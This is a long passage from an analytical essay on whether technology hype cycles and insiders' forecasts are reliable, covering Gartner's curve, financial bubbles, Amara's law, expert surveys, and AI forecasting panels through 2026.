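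Three technologies are too few to show how often the pattern occurs. The criticism of the method, however, applies regardless of how many technologies are studied. Without an agreed measure, two analysts can use the same data to place a technology at different points on the hype cycle, with no way to settle who is right.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of the cycle and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They proposed keeping the idea of hype but studying it within conventional life-cycle models, by looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries in the data. Shi and Herniman add that hype may differ between groups, because early adopters tend to follow technical publications and late adopters tend to follow the mainstream press. If so, a peak in newspaper coverage may come years after a peak among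 engineers, or occur without one.

The best-known review came from Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had marketed technology at VMware and Netscape. He checked how two decades of Gartner's emerging-technology charts had turned out, after finding that nobody seemed to have done so. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening, in which he describes the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had since become too common to remark on. Emergent computing had vanished from public discussion. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer.

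More than 200 technologies had appeared on Gartner's charts by 2016. According to a summary by TechRecipe, Mullany found that only a few of them, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, had followed the hype cycle. *Worth Reading* (2020) reports his further conclusion that people had failed to notice major technologies that were becoming mainstream. Gartner's analysts have admitted that they left the smartphone off their charts, and they now use this omission as a warning when they train new colleagues.

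Mullany's count doesn't separate technologies that didn't follow the curve from any that followed it without Gartner noticing in time. Analysts also removed some technologies from the charts before their histories were complete. "A few in 200" is therefore a fair measure of Gartner's charts as forecasts, but it probably understates how many technologies go through a boom, a crash and a recovery.

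Case studies have found the hype cycle in some fields and not in others. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. They found that the patterns of hype varied a lot, and concluded that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, when a project fails, investors might lose faith in it but not in the field, or the failure might discredit everyone in the field.

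The evidence most favourable to the hype cycle comes from a 2012 study in the Netherlands, described by Shi and Herniman. Alkemade and Suurs collected several thousand public statements about three alternative fuels, made between 2000 and 2008, and recorded whether each was positive or negative, how specific it was and who made it. They found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels. Positive statements greatly outnumbered negative ones, and the number of positive statements over time looked much like Gartner's curve. For natural gas and hydrogen, specific or short-term statements rose and fell sharply at first, and became common again only several years later.

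This method is better than counting articles because it records what people said they expected. But expectations for three fuels in one country over nine years may have risen and fallen together because of shared causes, such as oil prices or government policy.

### How many technologies recover

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) made a broader estimate by tracing breakthrough technologies over time. It found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to widespread adoption. Many others became widely used without a crash. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten never rose again.

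If four in ten technologies that enter the trough recover, and these recoveries amount to a fifth of all technologies, then half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4). This assumes that every recovery counts as a complete cycle. If some technologies recover only enough to serve a small niche, total recoveries exceed a fifth, and more than half of all technologies must have entered the trough. For example, if 25% recovered, 62.5% must have entered it.

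Out of 100 technologies, then, about 50 would crash, and 20 of those would recover while 30 would not. Linden and Fenn's claim about overenthusiasm and disillusionment could be nearly right, since half or somewhat more of the technologies go through both, but recovery is much less reliable.

A technology that has just crashed has a 40% chance of recovery. Whether the crash is a bad sign depends on how many of the 50 technologies that never crash become widely used. If 30 do, their success rate is 60%, higher than that of technologies that crash. If only ten do, because most new technologies never attract much interest, the rate is 20%, and a technology that has crashed is more likely to succeed. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

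The 40% may also be too high. People tend to call a technology a breakthrough after it has succeeded, so a sample of breakthroughs probably includes too many technologies that recovered.

### Which innovations produce financial bubbles

Financial bubbles are easier to date than expectations because share prices leave a record. Most histories of bubbles include only technologies that had one, so they can't show what distinguished those technologies from the rest. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them. They read newspapers from the time to learn what people believed, and reconstructed some share prices that were missing from databases.

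Radio had one of the most dramatic booms. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. Adjusted for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time the company earned most of its money from television. Radio spread widely in the meantime, so investors could be right about the technology and still lose nearly everything. Goldfarb and Kirsch found weaker booms and busts for television and the telephone, and none for insulin, even though it transformed the treatment of children with diabetes.

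They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the innovation, or which companies will.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend closely on the innovation.
- Investors share a persuasive story about how the technology will develop.
- Many of the investors are novices.

The early telephone business met some of these conditions but not others. In 1879 National Bell struggled to sell shares at $50, half their face value. Within months it had settled a dispute with its main rival, Western Union, and was selling the last of them for $600. But few members of the public could buy shares. Even the smaller shareholders held an average of more than $1,100 of stock at face value, about three times what an American worker earned in a year. Goldfarb and Kirsch found from old Boston newspapers that after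 1881, when the shares were easier to buy, a successor company's stock rose from $145 to $296 and then fell to $150.

Part of their explanation is circular. They call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with an influx of novices and an identifiable story, so bubbles meet two of the four conditions by definition. Their framework is more informative if it can predict booms and busts of any kind. They tried it on 30 more recent technologies, including personal computers and keyhole surgery, and also discuss innovations for which it predicted bubbles that did not occur.

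In their account of the dot-com boom, venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% in 2000, and fund managers under 35 were more likely than their older colleagues to buy technology shares. Newcomers therefore supplied much of the money, which fits poorly with the idea that long experience in a field makes people overrate it. But booms attract newcomers, so their growing share may have been a result of the enthusiasm rather than its cause.

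### Models that reproduce the curve

Several researchers have modelled what could cause the pattern. Hashemi and colleagues produced a peak and a collapse without any change in the technology. In their model, enthusiastic opinions about a new technology enter a shared pool, and the number of opinions in the pool represents collective expectations. Experts read the opinions, oldest first, and put each one back as a fresh, enthusiastic opinion unless it has waited longer than a set limit. In that case they remove it, because bad news has had time to make it sceptical.

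Suppose ten opinions arrive each week, the experts can read 50 a week, and the limit is four weeks. The pool reaches 200 in week 20. An opinion that joins then has to wait four weeks, so the experts start removing opinions in week 24, when the pool holds 240. They remove 50 a week while ten arrive, so about 40 remain by week 29. The pool falls much faster than it rose because the backlog of opinions turns sceptical at almost the same time. It then starts to fill again, so these rules can produce repeated booms like Bitcoin's.

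Hashemi and colleagues modelled only the social part of the hype cycle and treated the technology's maturity as a separate component. *Modeling Hype* describes a simulation that includes both. In the simulation, the media amplify expectations until performance disappoints people and adoption slows, and the recovery comes as the technology improves. This is close to Gartner's explanation.

*Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) presents a model that generates the whole hype cycle, including the recovery, from social dynamics alone. It shows that public expectations can rise, fall and rise again even if the technology has not matured or spread.

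A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it caused any real boom. Still, if improving and stagnant technologies can both produce the same curve, renewed enthusiasm is not evidence that a technology has matured, though people often treat it as such. Investors would have to check the technology's performance or count its users to find out.

### Amara's law

Amara's law, named after the American researcher Roy Amara, is the similar claim that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Supporters of a disappointing technology can cite it as a reason for patience, but it needs testing like any other forecast. A fair test would compare predictions that similar people made at the same time for a near date and a distant date. The tester would also have to define the short run in advance, or a defender could extend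 it until the law came true.

Forecasts of nuclear power contradict the law. American forecasts from 1974 overestimated the country's nuclear capacity in 1980 by a factor of about two, and its capacity in 2000 by a factor of roughly nine to fourteen.

When people get a growth rate wrong, the error in their forecast should compound over time. The IAEA's forecast for 2000 required world nuclear capacity to grow by about 16% a year, but it grew by 5.5%. The ratio of forecast to actual capacity therefore increases by about 10% each year, reaching 1.6 after five years and more than ten after 25. Amara's law holds only if growth is slower than people expect at first and faster later. Some technologies grow this way, but many don't.

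Solar power contradicts the other half of the law, because the International Energy Agency's 2009 scenario was an underestimate even in the short run and was already far too low by 2016. Artificial intelligence fits better, since Simon and Newell expected too much of computers within ten years, and many people probably expected too little after the second AI winter. But these were different people writing decades apart, whereas the law is supposed to describe how the same people judge both periods.

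Much of the law's appeal may come from the examples people choose, such as the internet, which crashed and then changed the world. The Economist estimates that three in five technologies that crash never recover. Anyone who had high long-term hopes for those technologies was too optimistic about both the short run and the long run.

### Gartner's defence

Gartner presents the hype cycle as an aid to decisions and tells clients to consider their appetite for risk. It says a bold company might adopt a technology early, knowing that it could fail, while a more moderate one should first ask for a proper comparison of costs and benefits. Linden and Fenn summarised the lesson as not investing in a technology just because it is fashionable, and not ignoring it just because it has disappointed people. They called the model a useful educational tool and recommended other methods for prioritising technologies.

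This advice would be sensible even if no technology ever followed the curve. But Gartner also advertises the method as showing how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast, and some clients treat it as one. A Gartner analyst recalled a client who had bought a technology early because of how fast Gartner predicted it would progress, and then could not put it to use. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the presenter is more cautious and says only that a technology "might actually reach" the final plateau.

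The same presentation puts generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) past the peak and in the trough. In its latest account of AI as a whole, published on 1 October, Gartner (2026) argued that companies' main question had changed from whether they could build things with AI to whether they could account for what their systems did and cost. Only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, but more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls.

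These two forecasts are compatible, since a company can cancel one project and keep another. Both have dates, so people can check them later. But they concern cost and adoption, and Gartner says that worries about generative AI have moved away from what the models can do. Seven weeks after Gartner published this account, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Businesses can be disappointed with their returns from a technology while its abilities grow quickly, so a trough on Gartner's chart is weak evidence about how much the technology will matter in history.

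### Whose expectations the studies measured

News counts measure journalists' attention, searches measure public curiosity, and share prices reflect the bets of investors, many of them new to the field. None of these measures shows what the people who researched or built the technologies believed, and Linden and Fenn blamed the first wave of hype mainly on the media. The study of Dutch fuels came closest to measuring insiders' beliefs, because Alkemade and Suurs recorded whether a statement came from a researcher, an entrepreneur or someone else. But people who speak in public may be seeking money or support, so their statements may not match their beliefs.

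Gartner's analysts study a technology for years without building it, though many worked in the field beforehand. One experienced analyst told interviewers that it is human nature to think the things you study are more advanced than they are, and to move them along the chart too quickly. The analyst thought younger and less experienced colleagues were more prone to this, which suggests that experience can also correct the error. This is one person's impression, and it concerns how mature a technology is, not how important it will become.

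To find out whether insiders' hopes rise and fall with publicity, someone would have to ask the same researchers the same questions confidentially every few years. Michie asked computer scientists a suitable question in a 1973 poll, but only once.

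## Whether insiders are more optimistic than outsiders

Governments have occasionally surveyed thousands of specialists about future technology, asking them all the same questions. Respondents did not have to defend their answers in public. Many of these surveys used the Delphi method, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Organisers often also ask respondents how well they know each topic, so researchers can compare the answers of those who know a field best with those who know it less well.

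### Self-rated knowledge and optimism

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared insiders with outsiders using Germany's 1993 Delphi survey and Austria's 1998 one. The more respondents said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic their assessments were. Among those who rated their own knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The experts with the highest self-ratings were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether it could bring economic leadership.

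The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. Tichy attributed it to the experts' personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. This explanation fits the pattern better than excitement about new science, which would produce the opposite pattern. When hospitals adopt a new way of sharing records, for example, most of the difficulty lies in changing how people work.

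*Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) puts the number of experts who answered the Austrian surveys at around 3,200, although this includes a survey on society and culture as well as the technology survey that Tichy used. Samples this large can reveal small differences, so the pattern may be real but too small to matter much for any single forecast.

Tichy, writing in 2002, could not check most of the forecasts against outcomes, because the Austrian survey normally looked 15 years ahead, to about 2013, and the German one about 30 years. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* that comparing such studies directly with what happened is usually very difficult. Tichy therefore showed that the top experts were more hopeful than other experts, but he did not show that they were wrong.

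He thought self-rating was an acceptable way to select experts, but wanted panels to include people with different levels of knowledge and different employers, so that the top specialists did not dominate.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage et al., 2021) summarised earlier reviews of forecasts with known outcomes. These reviews found that many expert forecasts were inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, meaning that the true value fell outside the expert's range too frequently. The solar and wind experts, who were too pessimistic, made the same error.

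Fye (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a technological forecast affected its accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, forecasts from experts had the highest number of predicted events that had happened. Experts may therefore be better at predicting what will happen than when it will happen, as Simon and Newell were in their predictions about computers and mathematics.

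People who only write about technology can also expect too much of it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines 40 breakthroughs that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had predicted. Ten to 15 years later, only four (10%) had achieved more than $10 billion in sales. The paper contrasts this with the predictions that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967, more than 40% of which later reviewers judged successful. But the two figures use different standards, and $10 billion in sales is a demanding one that an invention could miss even if it saved many lives.

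### MacKenzie's certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that confidence does not simply rise as people get closer to a technology, which seems to contradict Tichy's conclusion. He drew partly on his research for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of the people who developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and the people who relied on them.

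MacKenzie distinguished three groups. The people who produce the technical knowledge are fairly uncertain about it, because they know which assumptions connect a test result to a claim about performance. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are the most certain. People who distrust the institution behind it, or favour a rival technology, are the least certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of the knowledge, the committed users form a dip in the middle, which gives the "certainty trough" its name. It is unrelated to the trough in Gartner's hype cycle. MacKenzie's graph is a sketch summarising case studies, so it doesn't show how large the differences are.

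Both findings can be true because optimism and certainty are different. Suppose three people forecast when a new type of battery will reach the market.

| Forecaster | Most likely year | Range they are 80% sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who develops it | 2035 | 2029 to 2055 |
| Manager whose firm has staked its future on it | 2034 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Chemist in another field | 2045 | 2032 to 2090 |

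The engineer is ten years more optimistic than the chemist, as Tichy would expect, and much less certain than the manager, as MacKenzie would expect. Tichy's top group probably included both engineers and managers, since either could truthfully claim to know the subject well. Tichy and MacKenzie also studied different questions. MacKenzie's missile engineers judged how well a machine performed, whereas Tichy's respondents judged innovations that mostly did not exist yet.

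The history of nuclear power fits MacKenzie's sketch reasonably well. Economic evaluations inside the Atomic Energy Commission were less optimistic than the speeches of its chairman, Lewis Strauss. Goodman and Krymm, who wrote of "certainty" about nuclear power's decisive role, used other people's cost figures and worked for an agency that promoted reactors. But a few examples chosen afterwards are weak support, because it is easy to sort people into the three groups once one knows what they said.

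Early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, British experts and members of the public forecast how severe it would be by the end of the year. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that the experts expected to be right 75% of the time. The non-experts, including those who scored well on a numeracy test, were less accurate and even more overconfident. Most experts expected fewer deaths and infections than occurred. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts' ranges were also too narrow, but they had predicted a worse epidemic than the one that followed.

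*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* found much the same in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall and more confident when they were right, but at least as confident when they were wrong. Expertise seems to reduce overconfidence without removing it. Neither study separated the people who produce knowledge from committed users, so these numbers don't test MacKenzie's most interesting claim, which is about the middle group.

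### Possible causes

A field could be much too optimistic simply because the most hopeful people choose to enter it. Suppose a group of students is considering a career in a technology that has a 20% chance of becoming important. A third of them put the chance at 10%, a third at 20% and a third at 30%. Their average estimate is correct, but if only the most hopeful third enter the field, a survey of its members will find an average estimate of 30%, one and a half times the true chance.

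The LEAP panel provides some evidence against a strong selection effect in AI. It includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, and the economists presumably did not choose their profession because they believed in AI. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these groups. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. However, only 20 of the industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to tell whether the builders of the most advanced systems are unusual. The economists had also agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so they were probably more interested in it than most economists.

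Money is another plausible cause. Patrick Winston recalled that AI researchers in the first boom made ever larger claims to get funding. Tichy's business respondents were also more optimistic than his academics. *From Nobel Prize to project management*, which reviews 70 years of cost data on transport projects, distinguishes optimism bias from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly give misleading forecasts, usually to get a project approved.

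Tichy found a difference between business and academia even in a confidential survey, which should remove much of the motive to mislead. This suggests, though not decisively, that respondents believed what they said. The Austrian survey was meant to identify national strengths in research with "sustained future potential", so its results could influence where the government spent money. Even anonymously, a specialist who wanted funding had a reason to rate his own field's prospects generously.

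The best-supported cause is that specialists concentrate on technical progress and overlook what happens after a product works. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) reviewed methods of forecasting health technologies and found only two earlier studies of how accurate such forecasts were. One checked 20 predictions about four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery and a new kind of breast imaging, and found five inaccurate. Its researchers blamed unusual licensing decisions, a lack of information about when products would become available, and the difficulty of predicting what insurers and health services would pay. All three concern institutions and markets more than whether the technology worked.

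Savage and colleagues tried to correct for this blind spot in a pilot study by briefing some forecasters on the policies, economic conditions and social factors that might affect a technology. These forecasters gave wider ranges than people who received no help. That is probably an improvement, because forecasters in this group tend to make their ranges too narrow, but this kind of pilot study can't show that the forecasts became more accurate.

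According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts are poor at estimating future costs, particularly for new technologies, but reliable at judging how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Sievert and colleagues asked experts for those judgements instead of price predictions, then used data on older technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall as production grew. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. Very wide ranges could also overlap with actual costs, so this result is encouraging but does not prove that the method is precise.

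However, specialists do not always overrate what they work on. In the second study that Doos and colleagues found, cancer doctors predicted which new drugs would have a significant impact over five years. They were good at identifying drugs that would not, but they missed 37% of the ones that later needed official guidance. Doctors have seen many drugs fail, and unlike the company that sells a new drug, they gain little from its success.

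The remaining explanation is that planners neglect past cases. Someone who estimates a tramline's cost by adding up the track, vehicles and labour will probably leave out costs that nobody has foreseen. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes a remedy called reference class forecasting, which was first used for a proposed tramline in Edinburgh. Planners look up how far similar projects exceeded their budgets and adjust the new estimate accordingly. If comparable lines typically overran by 40%, for instance, an estimate of £250 million becomes £350 million. The method corrects for both honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, because it doesn't require knowing why the earlier estimates were too low.

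Outsiders neglect past cases too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament described below, neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured the rules.

### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Because 38 of its questions have resolved, its forecasts can be compared with outcomes, a comparison Tichy could not make. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

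| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts underestimated AI, but by less than the superforecasters did. On average, they gave these results a probability of less than 25%, about two and a half times what the superforecasters gave. They were furthest off on the Olympiad, where AI reached the gold standard after they had given it less than a one in eleven chance.

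The experts did worse than the superforecasters on renewable hydrogen and carbon capture, but both groups were so wrong about carbon capture that it hardly matters which was closer. The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture in 2024 as there was, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

A natural reading is that experts were more optimistic about everything, and were right only where progress was fast. If one group always expects more progress than the other, its forecasts will be more accurate whenever the technology does better than the midpoint of the two groups' forecasts, and less accurate whenever it does worse. The group's successes would then be evidence about the technology rather than about its skill. This reading is consistent with the two groups' nearly identical overall accuracy, and with the experts leaning towards more progress on all six of these questions.

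The six questions are not enough to establish a general habit, though. The institute singled them out partly because the results were surprising, and many of the other 32 concerned subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons, where it is unclear which answer is hopeful. The institute also compared superforecasters with experts answering within their own fields, so AI specialists made the AI forecasts and people who study climate change presumably made the energy forecasts. Two groups of specialists with the same tendency are weaker evidence of a general habit than one group that showed it in both fields.

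These insiders were also not typical. People who join a tournament about existential risk may expect rapid progress in AI because it worries them, so the results are weak evidence about how optimistic engineers or founders are.

Even analyses of the same tournament define "expert" differently. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* combines the domain experts with specialists in other fields and in existential risk generally. This broader group expected spending on the largest AI training run to grow by 5.7 to 19.5% a year from a base of $60 million. The superforecasters expected 6.4 to 11% from a base of $35 million. The research organisation Epoch AI used 34 to 91.4% in its own model.

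At 11% a year, $35 million grows to about $100 million after a decade. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. The experts had started with much higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion with the other participants. The discussion moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction, so sometimes the optimists' first forecast isn't the one that needs correcting.

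LEAP's larger set of questions allows a better test of whether experts are consistently more optimistic. In its first three surveys, in 2025, superforecasters' forecasts of AI were statistically indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%. Drug discovery was one area where they expected more. They forecast that by 2040, drugs discovered with AI would earn 45% of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs, whereas experts forecast 25%.

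By spring 2026 the superforecasters were also slightly more optimistic than the experts on some central questions. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, they gave a median of 2028 and the experts gave 2030. The order changed within a year, probably because the superforecasters reacted more strongly to what AI systems had achieved in the meantime. A fixed temperament can't easily explain the change.

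### AI's expected importance by 2040

LEAP also asks directly about historical importance, using Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. The lowest levels are for ideas that hardly anyone uses. Level 6 is for a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder, and levels 7, 8 and 9 are for technologies of the decade, century and millennium, so each step up is about ten times rarer. Panel members divide 100% among the levels according to how likely they think AI is to be at each one in 2040.

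| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will match electricity in importance (level 8), a 35% chance that it will surpass it (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10), and a 30% chance that it will fall short (level 7 or below). Their mean of 8.06 therefore doesn't show a consensus that AI will resemble electricity.

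The superforecasters' answers were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the top three levels. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people expect so much of AI because they are close to it. Superforecasters earned their status by predicting mostly geopolitical events, and few of them make a living from AI. In 2026 they were 0.17 of a level below the experts and 0.64 above the public, so on this question they were much closer to the insiders than to other outsiders.

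Superforecasters are not completely independent of the insiders, however, because they read what AI researchers publish. If the researchers were too optimistic, attentive outsiders could be too. The public's lower numbers might then reflect a healthy distance from the researchers' enthusiasm, or they might reflect less knowledge of what current systems can do. The public's record gives some support to the second explanation. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of the educated public was far less accurate than either group, and only about 3% of tournament participants would have scored worse than the typical member of that sample.

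The rise over nine months was also modest for most people. Among those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. The clearest change was in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43% chose it.

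People who expect AI to be extremely important seem to make different near-term predictions, so their views can be partly checked before 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 also predicted higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. However, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that such machines are decades away, and he disagrees with people who expect them soon partly about how much can be learned from test scores, so high scores alone should not change his mind.

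### AI forecasts and results to December 2026

The clearest result so far concerns the Millennium Prize Problems. The panel's experts gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve one by 2027, but by November 2026 it had helped to solve two, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that on the day Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

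Closeness to AI made little difference to the answers, though a single question can't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers, and the experts differed much more among themselves than the groups did from each other. The experts' median for 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. The reasons people gave would have been a better guide to whom to believe than their profession.

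AI's ability to write software also improved faster than forecasters expected. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long a task, in hours of human expert time, a model can complete at a given success rate. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. All three groups had expected the record to roughly double in eight months, but it did so in less than three weeks.

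By December the strongest models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' median forecast for when models would complete eight-hour tasks four times out of five was 2030. That is a stricter standard than "often", but the forecast now looks too late.

The gap between experts and the public is wider on other questions. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The problems resemble those that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Since AI has now helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, the public's figure is probably too low, and the experts' may be too.

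Forecasts about adoption may test Tichy's explanation more directly. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. The experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in the United States by then, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The public expected 12%, and the superforecasters 8%. If specialists judge technical progress well but miss the obstacles to using it, the panel's organisers should find in 2030 that the experts did well on mathematics and software but tended to overestimate the use of driverless cars and AI at work.

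Most of the panel expects human-level AI much later than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In spring 2026 the panel considered a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

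Not all of the company heads were using this definition, which may explain part of the difference. Their forecasts also help them raise billions of dollars. But they see unreleased models before outsiders do, and people who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate, so the company heads' financial interest is not a reason to believe the opposite of what they say.

Researchers outside these companies have moved in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had put the date at 2060. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the 13-year change suggests that many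 researchers had not expected anything like it so soon.

The organisers also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation fully. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the answers ought to be close. The combined forecast for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. The question's wording changed the answer by far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters on LEAP, so it is risky to treat any single survey date as what insiders believe.

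## What the record implies for claims of a decisive era

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI's importance in 2040, so anyone deciding how far to trust them has to look at how forecasts about older technologies turned out. The table compares the main cases, including two in which specialists underestimated the technology.

| Case | Insiders who made the forecast | What they forecast | Where they went wrong | Dissent among insiders | Outsiders |
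|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, 1954–74 | Officials who funded reactors, analysts at agencies that promoted them | Very cheap power, half the world's electricity by 2000 | Cost, spread, importance for electricity | Electricity companies and some government economists, in 1954 | Many energy forecasters also overestimated demand |
| AI, 1957–73 | Researchers who built programs | Chess champion and major theorem in ten years, human-level machines in a generation | Date | Shannon, and most researchers polled in 1973 | Bellman, Pierce and Dreyfus objected |
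| Expert systems, 1980s | Companies that sold them | A large and growing market | Spread | Winston, McDermott, Minsky, Schank | Investors and governments shared the enthusiasm |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Two researchers | Fusion at room temperature | Whether it works | Other electrochemists | Most nuclear physicists doubted it |
| Nanotechnology, 1986–2000 | Drexler, who designed assemblers in theory, and officials who funded research | Assemblers, and $1 trillion of products a year by 2015 | Assemblers undecided, products depend on the count | Smalley, on assemblers | Market researchers made even larger forecasts |
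| Cryptocurrency, since 2008 | Token owners and developers | Replacement of banks and state money | Spread and importance, so far | Nakamoto claimed much less | Some economists were dismissive, many companies hopeful |
| Atomic energy, 1933 | Rutherford, a researcher | No practical power from atoms | Whether it works (too pessimistic) | Soddy, Szilard | Unknown |
| Solar power, 2007–16 | Energy specialists | Slower falls in cost | Cost (too pessimistic) | Unknown | Simple statistical models were also too pessimistic |

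Of these technologies, only cold fusion seems to have failed because the claimed effect did not exist. Nuclear reactors, expert systems and blockchains all worked, but their promoters misjudged cost, timing or demand. A working prototype is therefore weak evidence that a technology will define an era.

Some insiders dissented in almost every boom, often in print and well before anyone knew the outcome. Outsiders were not reliably wiser, since many energy forecasters and technology executives were also too hopeful. Several critics who were right, such as Shannon and Winston, were insiders.

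The cases differ most in how soon anyone could check the claim and in what the forecasters stood to gain. People could check the cold fusion claim within weeks but had to wait 25 years to check the nuclear forecasts.

### How much a claim should change belief

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of new technologies define an era. Insiders predict it for 90% of the technologies that will and for 20% of those that won't. Out of 10,000 technologies, 100 define an era, and insiders predict this for 90 of them. They also predict it for 1,980 of the other 9,900. So 90 of their 2,070 predictions are true, and hearing one should raise the probability from 1% to about 4%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

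(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.009 ÷ 0.207 ≈ 0.043

About 96% of the insiders' predictions in this example are false, yet each one still more than quadruples the probability that the technology will define an era. We should expect most predictions of rare events to fail, so a historical record of mostly failed predictions doesn't show that insiders know nothing.

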